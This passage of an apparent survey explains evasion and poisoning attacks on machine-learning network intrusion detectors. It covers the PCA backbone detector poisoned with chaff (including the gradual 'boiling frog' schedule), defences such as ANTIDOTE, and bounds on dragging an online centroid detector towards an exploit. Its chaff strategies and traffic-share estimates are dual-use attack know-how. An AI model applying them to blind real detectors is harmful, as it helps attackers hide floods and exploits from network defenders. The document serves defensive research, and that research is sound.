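Modelling pairs of bytes gained the defender little, and in some settings the attacker needed fewer packets, as the table of packet counts shows. A disguised attack must then also put its bytes in a plausible order. Fogla and colleagues proved that finding a byte-for-byte code that produces only normal pairs is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But the attacker doesn't need a perfect code, and a quick approximation was enough. Attacks got higher anomaly scores when pairs were modelled, but so did normal traffic, so the defender had to raise the alarm threshold.

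Detectors may be harder to evade if they use features that reflect what an attack has to do. Fogla and colleagues thought that detectors that look for executable code in a payload could still catch a blended attack, although this takes more computation than counting bytes. In Ennaji and colleagues' experiment, a check of expected packet timing missed 92% of the altered backdoor traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when shifts of up to one second were allowed. An attacker who makes larger shifts for a stronger effect is therefore more likely to be detected.

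*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers the opposite approach, giving the detector fewer features so that an attacker has fewer to manipulate. This makes the detector less accurate even when nobody manipulates the features. With 12 features, the F1 score was between 0.960 and 0.978, compared with more than 0.995 for 30 or more, which means at least four to eight times as many errors for each attack caught.

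### Several models

A defender can also run several detectors and raise an alarm if any of them does. If four detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. An attacker who shapes the traffic undermines this independence, because a flow that closely resembles real benign traffic may evade every detector. Fogla and colleagues therefore recommend models with independent features, so that matching one profile does not help an attacker match the others.

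Ennaji and colleagues combined four checks on timing and packet order. With shifts of up to 0.1 seconds, 83.6% of the altered traffic escaped all four, compared with 92.2% when the timing check was used alone. At one second, the rates were 34.0% and 34.3%, so adding the other three checks made almost no difference. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. Four detectors that each flag 0.1% of a million benign flows can produce up to 4,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 from a single detector.

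### Randomised models

Fogla and colleagues also proposed keeping part of the model secret. The detector would choose a distance at random before training and count pairs of bytes that far apart, instead of adjacent pairs. An attacker who knew the algorithm would still have to guess the distance, or several distances if the defender combined models. Their preliminary results suggested that such models can still represent normal traffic accurately, but detection overhead grows in proportion to the number of models.

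An attacker may be able to find the secret distance by trial and error. If there are ten possible distances and the choice stays fixed after training, an attacker who can see which attempts succeed needs at most ten guesses. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vu later built a detector on byte pairs of this kind and reported that it detected web attacks better than PAYL. They tested it on recorded attacks, so the result does not establish that the features resist deliberate blending.

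Liu and colleagues suggest changing the model at random while it is in use, so that an attacker cannot learn one fixed boundary. They have not tested this, but two of their experiments give some indication of how much randomness might help. When they gave NetMasquerade wrong feedback 5% of the time, its success rate fell by only about six percentage points. They also tried BARS, a defence that trains with random noise and guarantees that a detector's decision will stay the same if the features change by less than a certain amount. NetMasquerade's inserted packets changed the features by more than that, and its success rate remained high. On some data sets it was higher than without BARS, probably because the noise made the detector less accurate.

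They conclude that a guarantee should limit changes to the traffic itself, such as the number of inserted packets. They also recommend training detectors on attacks with altered packets. This would teach a detector to recognise the alterations its developers thought of, but an attacker who knows about the training can look for others.

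## Slow poisoning of a backbone anomaly detector

If a detector retrains on its own network's traffic, an attacker can poison it before launching the real attack, instead of disguising traffic to get past an unchanged detector. The classic demonstration uses a detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot introduced in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004) to find floods and other sudden changes in traffic volume on backbones, the fast networks that connect cities.

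### How the detector works

Traffic enters and leaves a backbone at sites called points of presence. In backbone research, a "flow" is all the traffic that enters at one point of presence and leaves at another, not a single connection. A denial-of-service attack on a distant victim increases the traffic in one such flow.

Measuring every flow directly requires costly monitoring at every entrance, but routers already count the bytes on each link. Each link count is the sum of the flows that cross the link:

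y = A·x

Here x lists the flow volumes and y lists the link volumes. The entry of A for link i and flow j is 1 if flow j crosses link i, and 0 otherwise. A flood that is obvious within its own flow can be barely visible on a link that carries many other flows, so the detector examines all links together.

1. The operator records the volume on N links in T successive intervals, which gives a matrix Y with T rows and N columns, and subtracts each link's average.
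2. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the traffic varies most. This direction is a list v of N weights, scaled to length 1, that makes ‖Yv‖² as large as possible. The next component is the direction at right angles to v that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on.
3. The first K components span the normal subspace.
4. The detector splits each new measurement y (again minus the averages) into a part inside the normal subspace and a residual. If P is the matrix with the K components as columns, the residual is y − PPᵀy.
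5. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. A formula called the Q-statistic calculates this threshold from the variance outside the normal subspace in the training data, assuming that traffic is roughly Gaussian.

This works because traffic on different links rises and falls together. In the two networks Lakhina and colleagues studied, each with more than 40 links, three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance. The leading components followed the daily cycle, while later ones contained isolated spikes. A flood affects only the links on one path, so it departs from the common pattern.

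In one week of traffic from the European backbone of Sprint, a US provider, the detector found all nine large anomalies and raised one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. On Abilene, a research network, it found five of six, with ten false alarms in 1,002 intervals. Lakhina and colleagues had identified the true anomalies by applying a statistical method to the flows themselves. They thought this method had missed some, so some of the false alarms may have been real anomalies.

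Traffic patterns change, so the operator has to recompute the components regularly. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, assumes that at the end of each week the operator discards the intervals that the detector flagged and trains a new detector on the rest. This procedure assumes that any traffic the old detector accepted is normal.

### Why extra variance blinds it

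PCA responds to variance regardless of its cause. Suppose a network has two links whose traffic volumes vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1, and the detector keeps one principal component. That component points along the first link, so the detector treats any change there as normal. A flood on the second link goes entirely into the residual. The residual has a standard deviation of 1, so with a threshold of three standard deviations, a flood of more than about 3 units will usually raise an alarm.

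If an attacker raises the second link's variance above 4 during training, the component aligns with that link instead. The detector then treats a flood on that link as normal, however large it is.

Smaller amounts of extra variance also help the attacker. At a variance of 3, the component still points along the first link, but the residual's standard deviation is 1.7 and the threshold is 73% higher.

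The component switches suddenly in this example because the links are uncorrelated. Links on a real network share flows, so the component turns gradually. For example, if the two links have a covariance of 0.5, the residual contains 99% of the length of a flood on the second link. After unrelated extra traffic has raised that link's variance to 5, the residual contains only 38%, so a flood must be about 2.6 times as large to leave the same residual.

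Lakhina and colleagues had already observed that an anomaly of a given size is harder to detect in a flow with high variance. Their formula guarantees detection of any flood larger than 2δ/r, where δ² is the alarm threshold and r is the share of the flood's length that falls into the residual. They treated a flow's variance as a property of the network, but an attacker can increase it and reduce r towards zero.

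### How much chaff the attacker needs

Chaff is traffic that an attacker sends only to influence what the detector learns. The amount needed depends on what the attacker knows about the existing traffic. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the second link's variance from 1 to 5. If the chaff is independent of the existing traffic, the two variances add, so the chaff needs a variance of 4.

If the chaff is k times the link's existing deviation from its average, it makes every deviation 1 + k times as large. The link's variance becomes (1 + k)² times its original value, which reaches 5 times at k = 1.24. The chaff's own variance is then k², or about 1.5, times the original. This is less than uncorrelated chaff would need, because the chaff rises and falls with the existing traffic.

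An attacker cannot send a negative amount of traffic, so they have to add the chaff to busy intervals. If the second link's volume is Gaussian, adding 2.26 times the excess over the mean in every above-average interval raises the variance to 5 and takes an average of 0.9 units of chaff per interval. An attacker who knows nothing about the traffic can reach the same variance by adding 4 units in a random half of the intervals, but this takes an average of 2 units per interval, more than twice as much.

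Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, tested three attackers with different knowledge:

- The uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff in randomly chosen intervals.
- The locally informed attacker knows the current volume y on the link where the chaff enters, perhaps from a compromised router. This attacker adds (max{0, y − α})^θ, where α is typically the link's average and θ controls the strength. Chaff therefore goes only into busy intervals, and the busiest get the most.
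- The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues call these abilities unrealistic and included this attacker to find out how effective chaff could be at best.

Rubinstein and colleagues solved a simplified version of the attacker's problem, and in their solution all the chaff goes along the path of the flow that the attacker wants to use later, rather than into one of the few huge flows that dominate the components. Their derivation assumes that normal traffic varies equally in every direction of the normal subspace, which they concede is not true in practice.

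None of the three attackers can delay or remove existing traffic or falsify the routers' byte counts. The uninformed and locally informed attackers only need to control some customers' machines, or a router, at one point of presence.

### One week of poisoning

The experiments used traffic recorded on Abilene between March and September 2004. The network had 12 points of presence and therefore 144 flows, including those that enter and leave at the same point. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, count 54 virtual links. Each of the 15 connections between points contributes two links, one in each direction, and each point adds one link for entering traffic and one for exiting traffic. The data contain the average volume on each link for every five minutes, or 2,016 readings per link each week. The detector kept four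 principal components.

In the 2009 experiments, Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one week of traffic with chaff added and tested it on the next. They chose the pair of weeks in which the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest floods. To simulate a flood, they replaced one flow's volume in one interval with a fixed value, 1.5 times the cutoff that Lakhina and colleagues had used for large anomalies on Abilene. They did this for every combination of flow and interval, which gave about 290,000 floods.

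| Attacker | Extra traffic on the poisoned links | False negative rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 4% | 2008 abstract |
| Locally informed | 4% | about 8% | 2008 abstract |
| Locally informed | 10% | 24% | 2008 abstract |
| None | 0% | 3.67% | 2009 paper |
| Locally informed | 10% | 28% | 2009 paper, repeated by Huang and colleagues in 2011 |
| Globally informed | 10% | 38% | 2009 paper |
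| Globally informed | 30% | over 90% | 2009 paper |

The 2008 abstract reports a sixfold increase, while Rubinstein's thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, gives a sevenfold increase. Huang and colleagues use the 28% figure. The difference is small compared with the effect.

Moving the alarm threshold does not repair the detector. Rubinstein and colleagues plotted its detection rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the curve was much worse than before the poisoning, and with 20% it was close to random guessing. Keeping more components did not help either, according to the 2008 abstract.

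The 28% false negative rate applies to a single five-minute interval, and an hour-long flood must go undetected in twelve of them. If the detector's misses were independent, the chance of that would be about one in four million. They are probably far from independent, because how easily a flood is detected depends on its path. Nelson measured how much of each flow falls into the residual over 24 weeks and found consistently low values for the flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which makes floods there easy to miss. An average of 28% could therefore mean that an attacker is fairly safe on some paths and almost certain to be caught on others. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that the attacker can try again, but every failed attempt raises an alarm.

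The larger effects also need conspicuous amounts of chaff. Rubinstein and colleagues think that 30% extra traffic in one week would probably attract attention.

### The boiling frog attack

An attacker can spread the poisoning over several weeks, starting with a little chaff and sending more every week. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will not notice if its water heats up slowly. Nelson suggests that this would suit someone who plans a flood for a known date, such as an election.

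The attack exploits the step that is supposed to keep the training data clean:

1. The current detector examines the week's traffic and discards the intervals it flags.
2. Because there is only slightly more chaff than the week before, most of it passes.
3. The operator trains the next detector on what remains. Its normal subspace lies a little closer to the target flow.
4. The new detector accepts more variation along that flow, so the attacker can send more chaff the following week.

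The example with two links shows what the attacker gains by waiting. Suppose volumes stay Gaussian and the operator discards intervals in which the residual exceeds three times its standard deviation in the previous week's accepted data. If the attacker raises the second link's variance from 1 to 5 at once, the filter discards 18% of the intervals. The rest have a variance of only 2.3, so the component does not turn.

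But the next threshold depends on the accepted variance of 2.3, so it rises from 3 to 4.6 units. If the attacker sends the same chaff in the second week, the filter discards only 4% of the intervals, and the accepted variance rises to just under 4. After a third week it reaches 4.7, which is enough to turn the component. The filter only delays the attack, although an operator should notice alarms in almost a fifth of the intervals in the first week.

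If the attacker instead raises the standard deviation by 5% a week, the filter discards about 0.5% of the intervals each week, compared with 0.3% when there is no attack. The component turns after 15 weeks. (Researchers have derived bounds on the speed of such an attack for simpler detectors.)

Rubinstein and colleagues tested four schedules that increased average traffic on the attacked links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Growth of 5% gave a false negative rate of 50% after three weeks, and growth of 15% gave more than 70%. The detector rejected about 5% of the chaff under the three slower schedules. It rejected considerably more under the 15% schedule at first, but after a month this had fallen to about 5% too, because the detector had trained on enough chaff to accept most of what followed.

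*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short account of the same attack, says that a moderately longer attack needs much less chaff. The growth rates suggest a smaller reduction. After three weeks of 5% growth, traffic is about 16% above its original level, while a single-week attack needs roughly 18% extra traffic for the same false negative rate. Over the three weeks, the slow attacker sends more chaff in total than the single-week attacker. The main advantage is that traffic never rises by more than 5% from one week to the next, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary growth.

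The evidence for the slow attack is weaker than for the single-week attack, because Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on artificial traffic. They had six months of Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. So they fitted a model to one week and used it to generate further weeks with the same daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional anomalies.

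They argue that this strengthens their result, since unchanging traffic is the easy case for the detector and it failed anyway. That is a fair point about the detector, but it doesn't show how the attack would go on a real network. Ordinary drift could hide the chaff, or turn the components in a direction the attacker did not plan for. An operator would also have little reason to retrain every week if real traffic were as unchanging as the artificial data.

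### Which assumptions the attack breaks

Huang and colleagues say that the attack violates both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. Each example is a five-minute reading of all links. Chaff moves some readings away from the normal subspace and towards a second one, so they no longer come from the same distribution as the others. Huang and colleagues add that the locally and globally informed attackers also violate independence, because their chaff depends on the data.

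Poisoned readings can be independent of one another even when the chaff depends on the data. The locally informed attacker's chaff in one interval depends on the volume in that interval. If α is a constant and the original readings were independent, the poisoned readings are independent too. They become dependent if the attacker spreads a limited amount of chaff over the week according to the traffic in all intervals, as the globally informed attacker does. In the boiling frog attack, the amount of chaff each week also depends on what the detector has already learned to accept.

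PCA ignores the order of the readings, which causes problems even without an attacker. According to Nelson, a 2007 study by Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found that routing outages can contaminate the normal subspace and that the results are sensitive to the number of components. Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May later traced these problems to the detector's failure to capture correlations over time and proposed a replacement for PCA that captures them. Nelson notes that nobody had yet tested whether their method resists poisoning.

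### The ANTIDOTE defence

Variance is easy to manipulate because it squares each deviation, so a few extreme values can dominate it. The detector that Rubinstein and colleagues propose, ANTIDOTE, looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation (MAD) instead:

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

For the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If the last number changes from 2 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 45, while the MAD stays at 1. An attacker has to control half of the values to move the MAD arbitrarily far, and no measure of spread can require more.

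ANTIDOTE also subtracts the spatial median from the data, where PCA subtracts the average. The spatial median is the point with the smallest total distance to all readings. Because no efficient method finds the direction with the largest MAD exactly, ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, an algorithm by Croux and colleagues that tries a grid of angles and repeatedly refines the best one.

The alarm threshold also had to change. Rubinstein and colleagues found more extreme residuals than a Gaussian distribution would predict. With the median-based components, the Q-statistic set the threshold so low that the detector would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and estimates its centre and width from medians, so a few poisoned readings cannot move the threshold far. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the Laplace threshold is 4.4 standard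 deviations above the centre, compared with 3.1 for a Gaussian.

Nelson reports that ANTIDOTE's error rates without poisoning were almost as good as the original detector's, although robust methods often perform worse on clean data. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the original detector deteriorated badly and ANTIDOTE only slightly. ANTIDOTE also protected nearly all of the flows and rejected more of the chaff. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) adds that its false positive rate under poisoning was significantly lower. However, Nelson found both detectors moderately vulnerable on the traffic that both enters and leaves the network at Washington.

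The strongest attacker in these comparisons optimised the chaff against PCA rather than ANTIDOTE, a common kind of weakness in research on defences. An attacker who knows that the detector uses medians would choose the chaff differently, and the example with two links suggests how. Multiplying the MAD by 1.48 makes it equal to the standard deviation for Gaussian data, and squaring the result makes it comparable with a variance. The first link then scores 4, as before.

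| Chaff on the second link | Variance | Squared scaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 6.7 units in a random tenth of the intervals | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2.26 times the excess in above-average intervals | 5 | 2.7 |
| 4 units in a random half of the intervals | 5 | 8.8 |

All three kinds of chaff turn the ordinary component towards the second link. The median-based component resists rare bursts and chaff in busy intervals, but it fails against a crude attacker who adds a constant amount half of the time. The readings then form two equally large groups, and the median can't be used to determine which is normal. A network with 54 links may behave differently, but the MAD's resistance always depends on how many intervals the attacker can reach. On this backbone, an attacker who controls some customers' machines can send chaff in as many intervals as they like, as long as each addition is small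 enough to avoid notice.

A median-based detector is also slower to adapt to legitimate changes. If a university starts a backup service that fills a link for a third of the day, the detector treats that traffic as outliers, as it would chaff, because it makes up a minority of the measurements. The detector may then raise alarms about the backups every week, and retraining will not stop the alarms.

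## How far an attacker can move a detector that keeps learning

The backbone experiments measured one kind of poisoning on one network. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) analyzed a simpler detector that updates itself after every observation it accepts. They calculated how much traffic an attacker needs to succeed and proved that, under some conditions, no amount is enough. They argue that experiments cannot establish security, because security depends on everything an attacker might do and not on what happens on average.

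### The detector and the attack

The detector represents each observation, such as a web request, as a point x in a space of features. It takes the average of the training points as its centre c and accepts a new point if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The detector accepts any point inside a ball of radius r and raises an alarm for any point outside it. PAYL, the payload detector, is a special case with its own measure of distance. After accepting a point, the detector recalculates the centre with that point included, while rejected points have no effect. Operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms, and it stays fixed during learning. A radius that adjusted itself would give an attacker something else to poison.

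The attacker's exploit, a piece of traffic that takes advantage of a flaw in the target, initially lies outside the ball. The attacker tries to drag the ball until it contains the exploit. Kloft and Laskov assume that the initial training data are clean and that the attacker can add points but can't change or delete any. They also assume that the attacker always knows the current centre. This last assumption is fairly realistic, because anyone who can listen to the server's traffic can calculate nearly the same centre.

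They measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement

D = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r

where c₀ is the original centre, cᵢ is the centre after i attack points, and a is a vector of length 1 that points from c₀ towards the exploit. D is therefore the number of radii that the centre has moved towards the exploit. If the exploit is six radii from the original centre, it is five radii outside the ball, and the attacker needs a displacement of 5.

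Each accepted point moves the centre towards itself, and a more distant point moves it further. The attacker's best choice is therefore the point on the edge of the ball nearest the exploit, c + r·a. This moves the edge slightly towards the exploit, and the attacker continues this boiling frog attack by placing the next point on the new edge.

### A detector that keeps all its data

Nelson and Joseph analysed this attack in *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (2006), for a detector that never discards a point. Suppose it starts with n training points. The first attack point then makes up 1/(n + 1) of the data. It lies one radius ahead of the centre, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on:

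D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the number of attack points needed:

i ≥ n·(e^D − 1)

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 147,000 points to move the detector by 5 radii. Each further radius multiplies the total data required by about 2.7.

The attacker needs even more points if the detector retrains in batches. Every attack point in a batch has to fit inside the ball as it was after the previous retraining, so a batch of any size moves the centre by less than one radius. If the detector retrains ten times during the attack, the attacker's best strategy is to double the total data each time, which takes about a million points for the same displacement.

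### Why forgetting makes the attack cheap

The accumulated data also prevent the detector from keeping up with legitimate changes. If the traffic changes permanently after the detector has collected a million points, the centre will be only halfway to the new average after another million. Kloft and Laskov called unlimited memory unrealistic for this reason in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), a shorter version of their analysis.

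They therefore studied detectors that keep only n points. In the version that is easiest to analyse, called average-out, each new point replaces an imaginary one at the current centre:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

An attack point on the edge is one radius from the centre, so it moves the centre by 1/n radii. Earlier attack points make no difference to this, and the displacement after i of them is

D = i/n

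With n = 1,000, a displacement of 5 now takes 5,000 points instead of 147,000.

Many systems use a sliding window, which drops the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov state, without a separate proof, that an attacker can defeat this rule in a similar way. A short calculation suggests that it is easier to defeat. The first n attack points replace the benign points around the original centre, which had been slowing the ball, so the ball speeds up. After that, the window contains only attack points, and the newest is always one radius ahead of their average. At a steady speed, the newest point is ahead of the average by half the distance that the window moves in n points, so the centre moves two radii for every n points.

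| Displacement in radii | All data kept | Average-out | Oldest dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 200 | 180 | 170 |
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,700 |

The table gives the approximate number of attack points for n = 1,000. Doubling the window doubles the number of points the attacker needs in the last two columns, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to follow a real change. The update rule can't slow only the attacker, because it treats accepted attack points and accepted benign points the same way. Nelson counts adaptability as one of the main strengths of learning systems and as something an attacker can subvert.

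The amount of past data the detector retains hardly matters for small displacements. This is important because real exploits may lie only just outside the ball.

### Choosing which point to drop

Dropping a random point does not help. On average, the dropped point lies at the centre, so the expected displacement is again i/n.

A more promising rule is to drop the point nearest to the new one. The centre then moves by (x − x_near)/n, which is small if the nearest old point is close. The rule also keeps the data varied, because an attacker who sends many similar points mostly replaces their own earlier points.

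The protection depends on how crowded the ball is. Kloft and Laskov give a rough argument based on volume. Suppose that each of n points sits in its own small ball of radius ρ, and that these small balls together fill the large one. Volume in d dimensions grows with the dth power of the radius, so n·ρ^d = r^d, or

ρ = r·n^(−1/d)

With 100 points in two dimensions, ρ is a tenth of the radius, and replacing an attack point's nearest neighbour moves the centre only a little. In 16 dimensions, ρ is 75% of the radius, and in 100 dimensions it is 95%. Almost every point is then far from all the others, so replacing the nearest neighbour moves the centre nearly as far as replacing a point at the centre would.

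They checked this by simulating 500 attack points against a detector that kept 100 points. The displacement grew linearly in every case, and faster in higher dimensions. With 100 dimensions, dropping the nearest point was even less secure than average-out. The simulated attacker only maximised the gain from each step, so one that planned several steps ahead might do better.

Web requests have enough dimensions for the attack. Kloft and Laskov described each request by the sequences of three adjacent bytes it contained, which gives 256³, or about 17 million, possible features. Most of these carry no information, but preserving 99% of the variance among 1,000 requests still took 250 dimensions.

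They then attacked a detector that had learned from 250 real requests and dropped the nearest point whenever it added a new one. They built the attack requests by joining pieces of normal requests in suitable proportions. An attacker could hide this text in a part of the request that the server ignores. For each of 20 exploits, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the training points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, before the ball included the exploit. Progress per request was about half of what average-out would allow, because real byte strings could only approximate the ideal attack points. The attack requests were also longer than usual, which a defender might notice.

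### A limit on the attacker's share

In the calculations so far, every new point comes from the attacker. On a working network, benign traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the incoming points. Kloft and Laskov assume that the benign points are i.i.d. with the original centre as their mean.

With average-out, an attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. A benign point moves it back by D/n on average, because the centre is D radii away from the benign mean. The expected change for each incoming point is therefore

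[ν − (1 − ν)·D] / n

This is positive at first and shrinks as the centre moves. It reaches zero when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

However long the attack lasts, the expected displacement, measured in radii, never exceeds the number of attack points per benign point. This limit is 1/19, or about 0.05 radii, when attack points make up 5% of the traffic, and 0.25 radii when they make up 20%. An attacker cannot expect to move the ball far enough to cover an exploit one radius outside it without sending at least half of all the traffic.

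A sliding window has the same limit. Once the centre settles, a share ν of the window lies one radius ahead of it and the rest averages to zero, so D = ν·(D + 1), which gives D = ν/(1 − ν).

The window size n affects how quickly the attacker approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. If the attacker supplies 5% of the incoming points, the centre moves 61% of the way to the limit in the first n points and 94% in 3n. This seems to remove the conflict between adapting and resisting poisoning, since a defender could use a short window to follow changes in traffic and still keep the attacker from moving the centre more than 0.05 radii.

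The limit applies only to the expected displacement, and the actual centre fluctuates around it. For n = 1,000 and a 5% share, by Kloft and Laskov's variance formula, the long-run standard deviation is at most 0.024 radii, almost half the limit. For n = 100,000 it is at most 0.0024. An attacker who knows the current centre can wait for a favourable fluctuation and launch the exploit then, which helps more when the window is short.

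### Stopping updates after too many false positives

The calculation also assumes that every benign point pulls on the centre, even one outside the ball, whereas a real detector rejects such points. As the ball moves towards the exploit, the benign points on the opposite side, which would have pulled it back hardest, fall outside it, so the attacker's influence grows.

Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false positive rate to prevent this. If the rate exceeds a limit α, the defender returns the detector to an earlier, safe centre. In the 2010 version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, the defender also switches off updates for a while. If benign traffic is symmetric around the original centre in the direction of the exploit, the expected displacement is at most

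(ν + α·(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)·(1 − α))

The false positive limit, α, appears twice because rejecting benign points leaves fewer of them to pull the centre back and shifts the average of the rest towards the exploit. When the attacker supplies 5% of the points, the bound is 0.058 radii for α = 0.5% and 0.17 for α = 10%, so a tight limit on false positives preserves most of the original guarantee.

The defender has to measure this rate while the attack is under way. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate. But somebody has to check which alarms were false.

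A legitimate change in traffic also raises the false positive rate. The defender would then return to an old centre that no longer fits and stop updating just when the detector needs to adapt. An attacker might cause the same reaction by sending odd but harmless requests, though Kloft and Laskov do not analyse such availability attacks.

### Experiments with web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web traffic from the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany, a total of 145,069 requests, and selected 2,950 at random for their experiments. For the attacks, they ran 20 exploits from Metasploit, a collection of tools for testing a system's defences, and adjusted them to resemble the normal requests in everything but their harmful content.

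They trained the detector on 1,000 requests and set the radius to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. All 20 exploits lay outside the ball, but only by 0.058 to 0.179 radii. According to the formula, an attacker needs between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to reach them. Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks with different shares on the nearest and the farthest exploit:

| Exploit | Distance outside the ball | Predicted share needed | Share that failed | Share that succeeded |
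|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions are very close, and they show that this detector had little protection. At distances below 0.2 radii, keeping all past data raises the attacker's effort by less than 10% compared with average-out, so the exponential bound has no practical use here. The defence depends almost entirely on limiting the attacker's share.

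Kloft and Laskov think that obtaining such a share could be prohibitively difficult on a highly visible site, but it would have been easy on their own institute's site, which received about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker could have reached a share of 5.5% by sending 840 requests a day, or about one every 100 seconds. With a share of 6% and a window of 1,000, the expected displacement reaches the nearest exploit after about 2,500 incoming requests. Roughly 150 of them would come from the attacker, and the attack would take about four hours.

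A defender can limit how many training points any one sender contributes. This makes the attack harder for someone with a single machine, but an attacker who controls many machines can divide the traffic among them.

### What drift does to the guarantee

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) depends on benign traffic continually pulling the centre back to its starting point. But real traffic drifts, which is why the detector updates itself.

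Suppose that the benign mean moves towards the exploit by δ radii for every n incoming points, and call its total movement so far m. A benign point now pulls the centre towards m instead of zero, so the expected change for each incoming point becomes

[ν + (1 − ν)·(m − D)] / n

The centre settles at a constant distance from the moving mean:

D = m + (ν − δ)/(1 − ν)

Because m keeps growing, D has no upper limit. With a 5% share and a drift of 0.01 radii per window, the displacement passes the supposed maximum of 0.053 within two windows. After ten windows it is about 0.14, and after 14 it reaches 0.179, the distance of the farthest exploit in the experiments.

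The attacker causes only part of this movement. Without an attack, the same drift would bring the ball to that exploit after about 19 windows. The attacker's contribution stays at roughly 0.05 radii, so the formula still limits how much the attacker adds to the drift. But it no longer assures the defender that the detector will keep rejecting the exploit. The limit on false positives would not help either, because the ball stays close to the benign traffic throughout.

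Drift may also go in another direction or away from the exploit. If its direction is random in a space of 250 dimensions, the part pointing towards a given exploit is typically about 6% of the whole. An attacker with several exploits can choose the one that the traffic is approaching, but nobody has shown how often this would work. Kloft and Laskov drew the benign requests at random from a fixed pool, which removed any drift that the ten days had contained.

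The daily cycle can break the guarantee even if benign requests look the same at all hours. The calculation assumes that the attacker's share of traffic, ν, is constant, but an attacker who sends at a constant rate has a larger share when benign traffic is light. If the number of benign requests varies eightfold, as the number of bytes did at Bellcore, an attacker with 5% of the traffic in the busy hour has 30% in the quiet hour. The limit then rises from 0.053 to 0.42 radii, which is more than enough for all 20 exploits.

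The attacker benefits only if the window is short enough for most of its contents to change during the quiet period. A window that covers a whole week has a fairly stable share of attack traffic, but it takes days to adapt to a legitimate change. So when traffic varies over time, the defender again has to choose between adapting quickly and resisting poisoning.

### Beyond a single ball

The bounds also apply to detectors with more complicated boundaries. Replacing the ordinary way of comparing two points with a kernel function can turn the ball into an irregular region of the original feature space, but the proofs still work because they use only averages and distances. The bounds can overestimate the danger, since an attacker may be unable to construct traffic that produces the ideal attack point. They do not apply to a neural detector whose response to a new training point is not a simple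 average.

Another defence filters the training data before the detector is trained on them. Cretu and colleagues proposed in 2008 to train many small models on different parts of the data and discard whatever some of them classify as anomalous. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues later extended this to detectors that keep learning, using earlier small models to clean the data for the next one. Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows the small models can send points that all of them accept. A new model trained on these points would be slightly poisoned, and the attacker could repeat the process.

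*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* later extended the study of poisoning from simple anomaly detectors to a widely used type of classifier. It constructs an attack for an attacker who knows the training data, but does not establish a limit on what an attacker can achieve.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper limits on a classifier's loss under a broad family of attacks. Their defender removes outliers and then trains the classifier on the remaining data. For each data set, their method gives the limit and a specific attack that comes close to it, so the defender can check how much the limit overstates the danger. They also consider an attacker who poisons the outlier filter itself.

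Their analysis assumes that the clean data is roughly stationary and that the defender trains only once, so its bound on the damage covers a single round of training. A detector that updates continually trains in many rounds, each starting from a model that has already learned from whatever the previous round's filter let through.

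## Attacks on drift detection and automatic retraining

Many recent intrusion detectors update their model only when traffic seems to have changed. They compare recent traffic with older traffic, and if the difference is large enough, the defender chooses some recent flows, obtains labels for them and trains a new model. Drago, Lorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, describe one such system. An attacker can interfere at every step:

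| Step | What the defender does | What an attacker can try |
|---|---|---|
| Detect drift | Compares recent traffic with older traffic | Hide a real shift or cause a false drift alarm |
| Choose samples | Picks the recent flows that look most unusual or uncertain | Keep attack flows out of the selection or crowd them out with decoys |
| Label them | Asks an analyst or lets a model guess | Get attack traffic labelled as benign |
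| Update the model | Trains it on the new examples | Make the new model forget old attacks |

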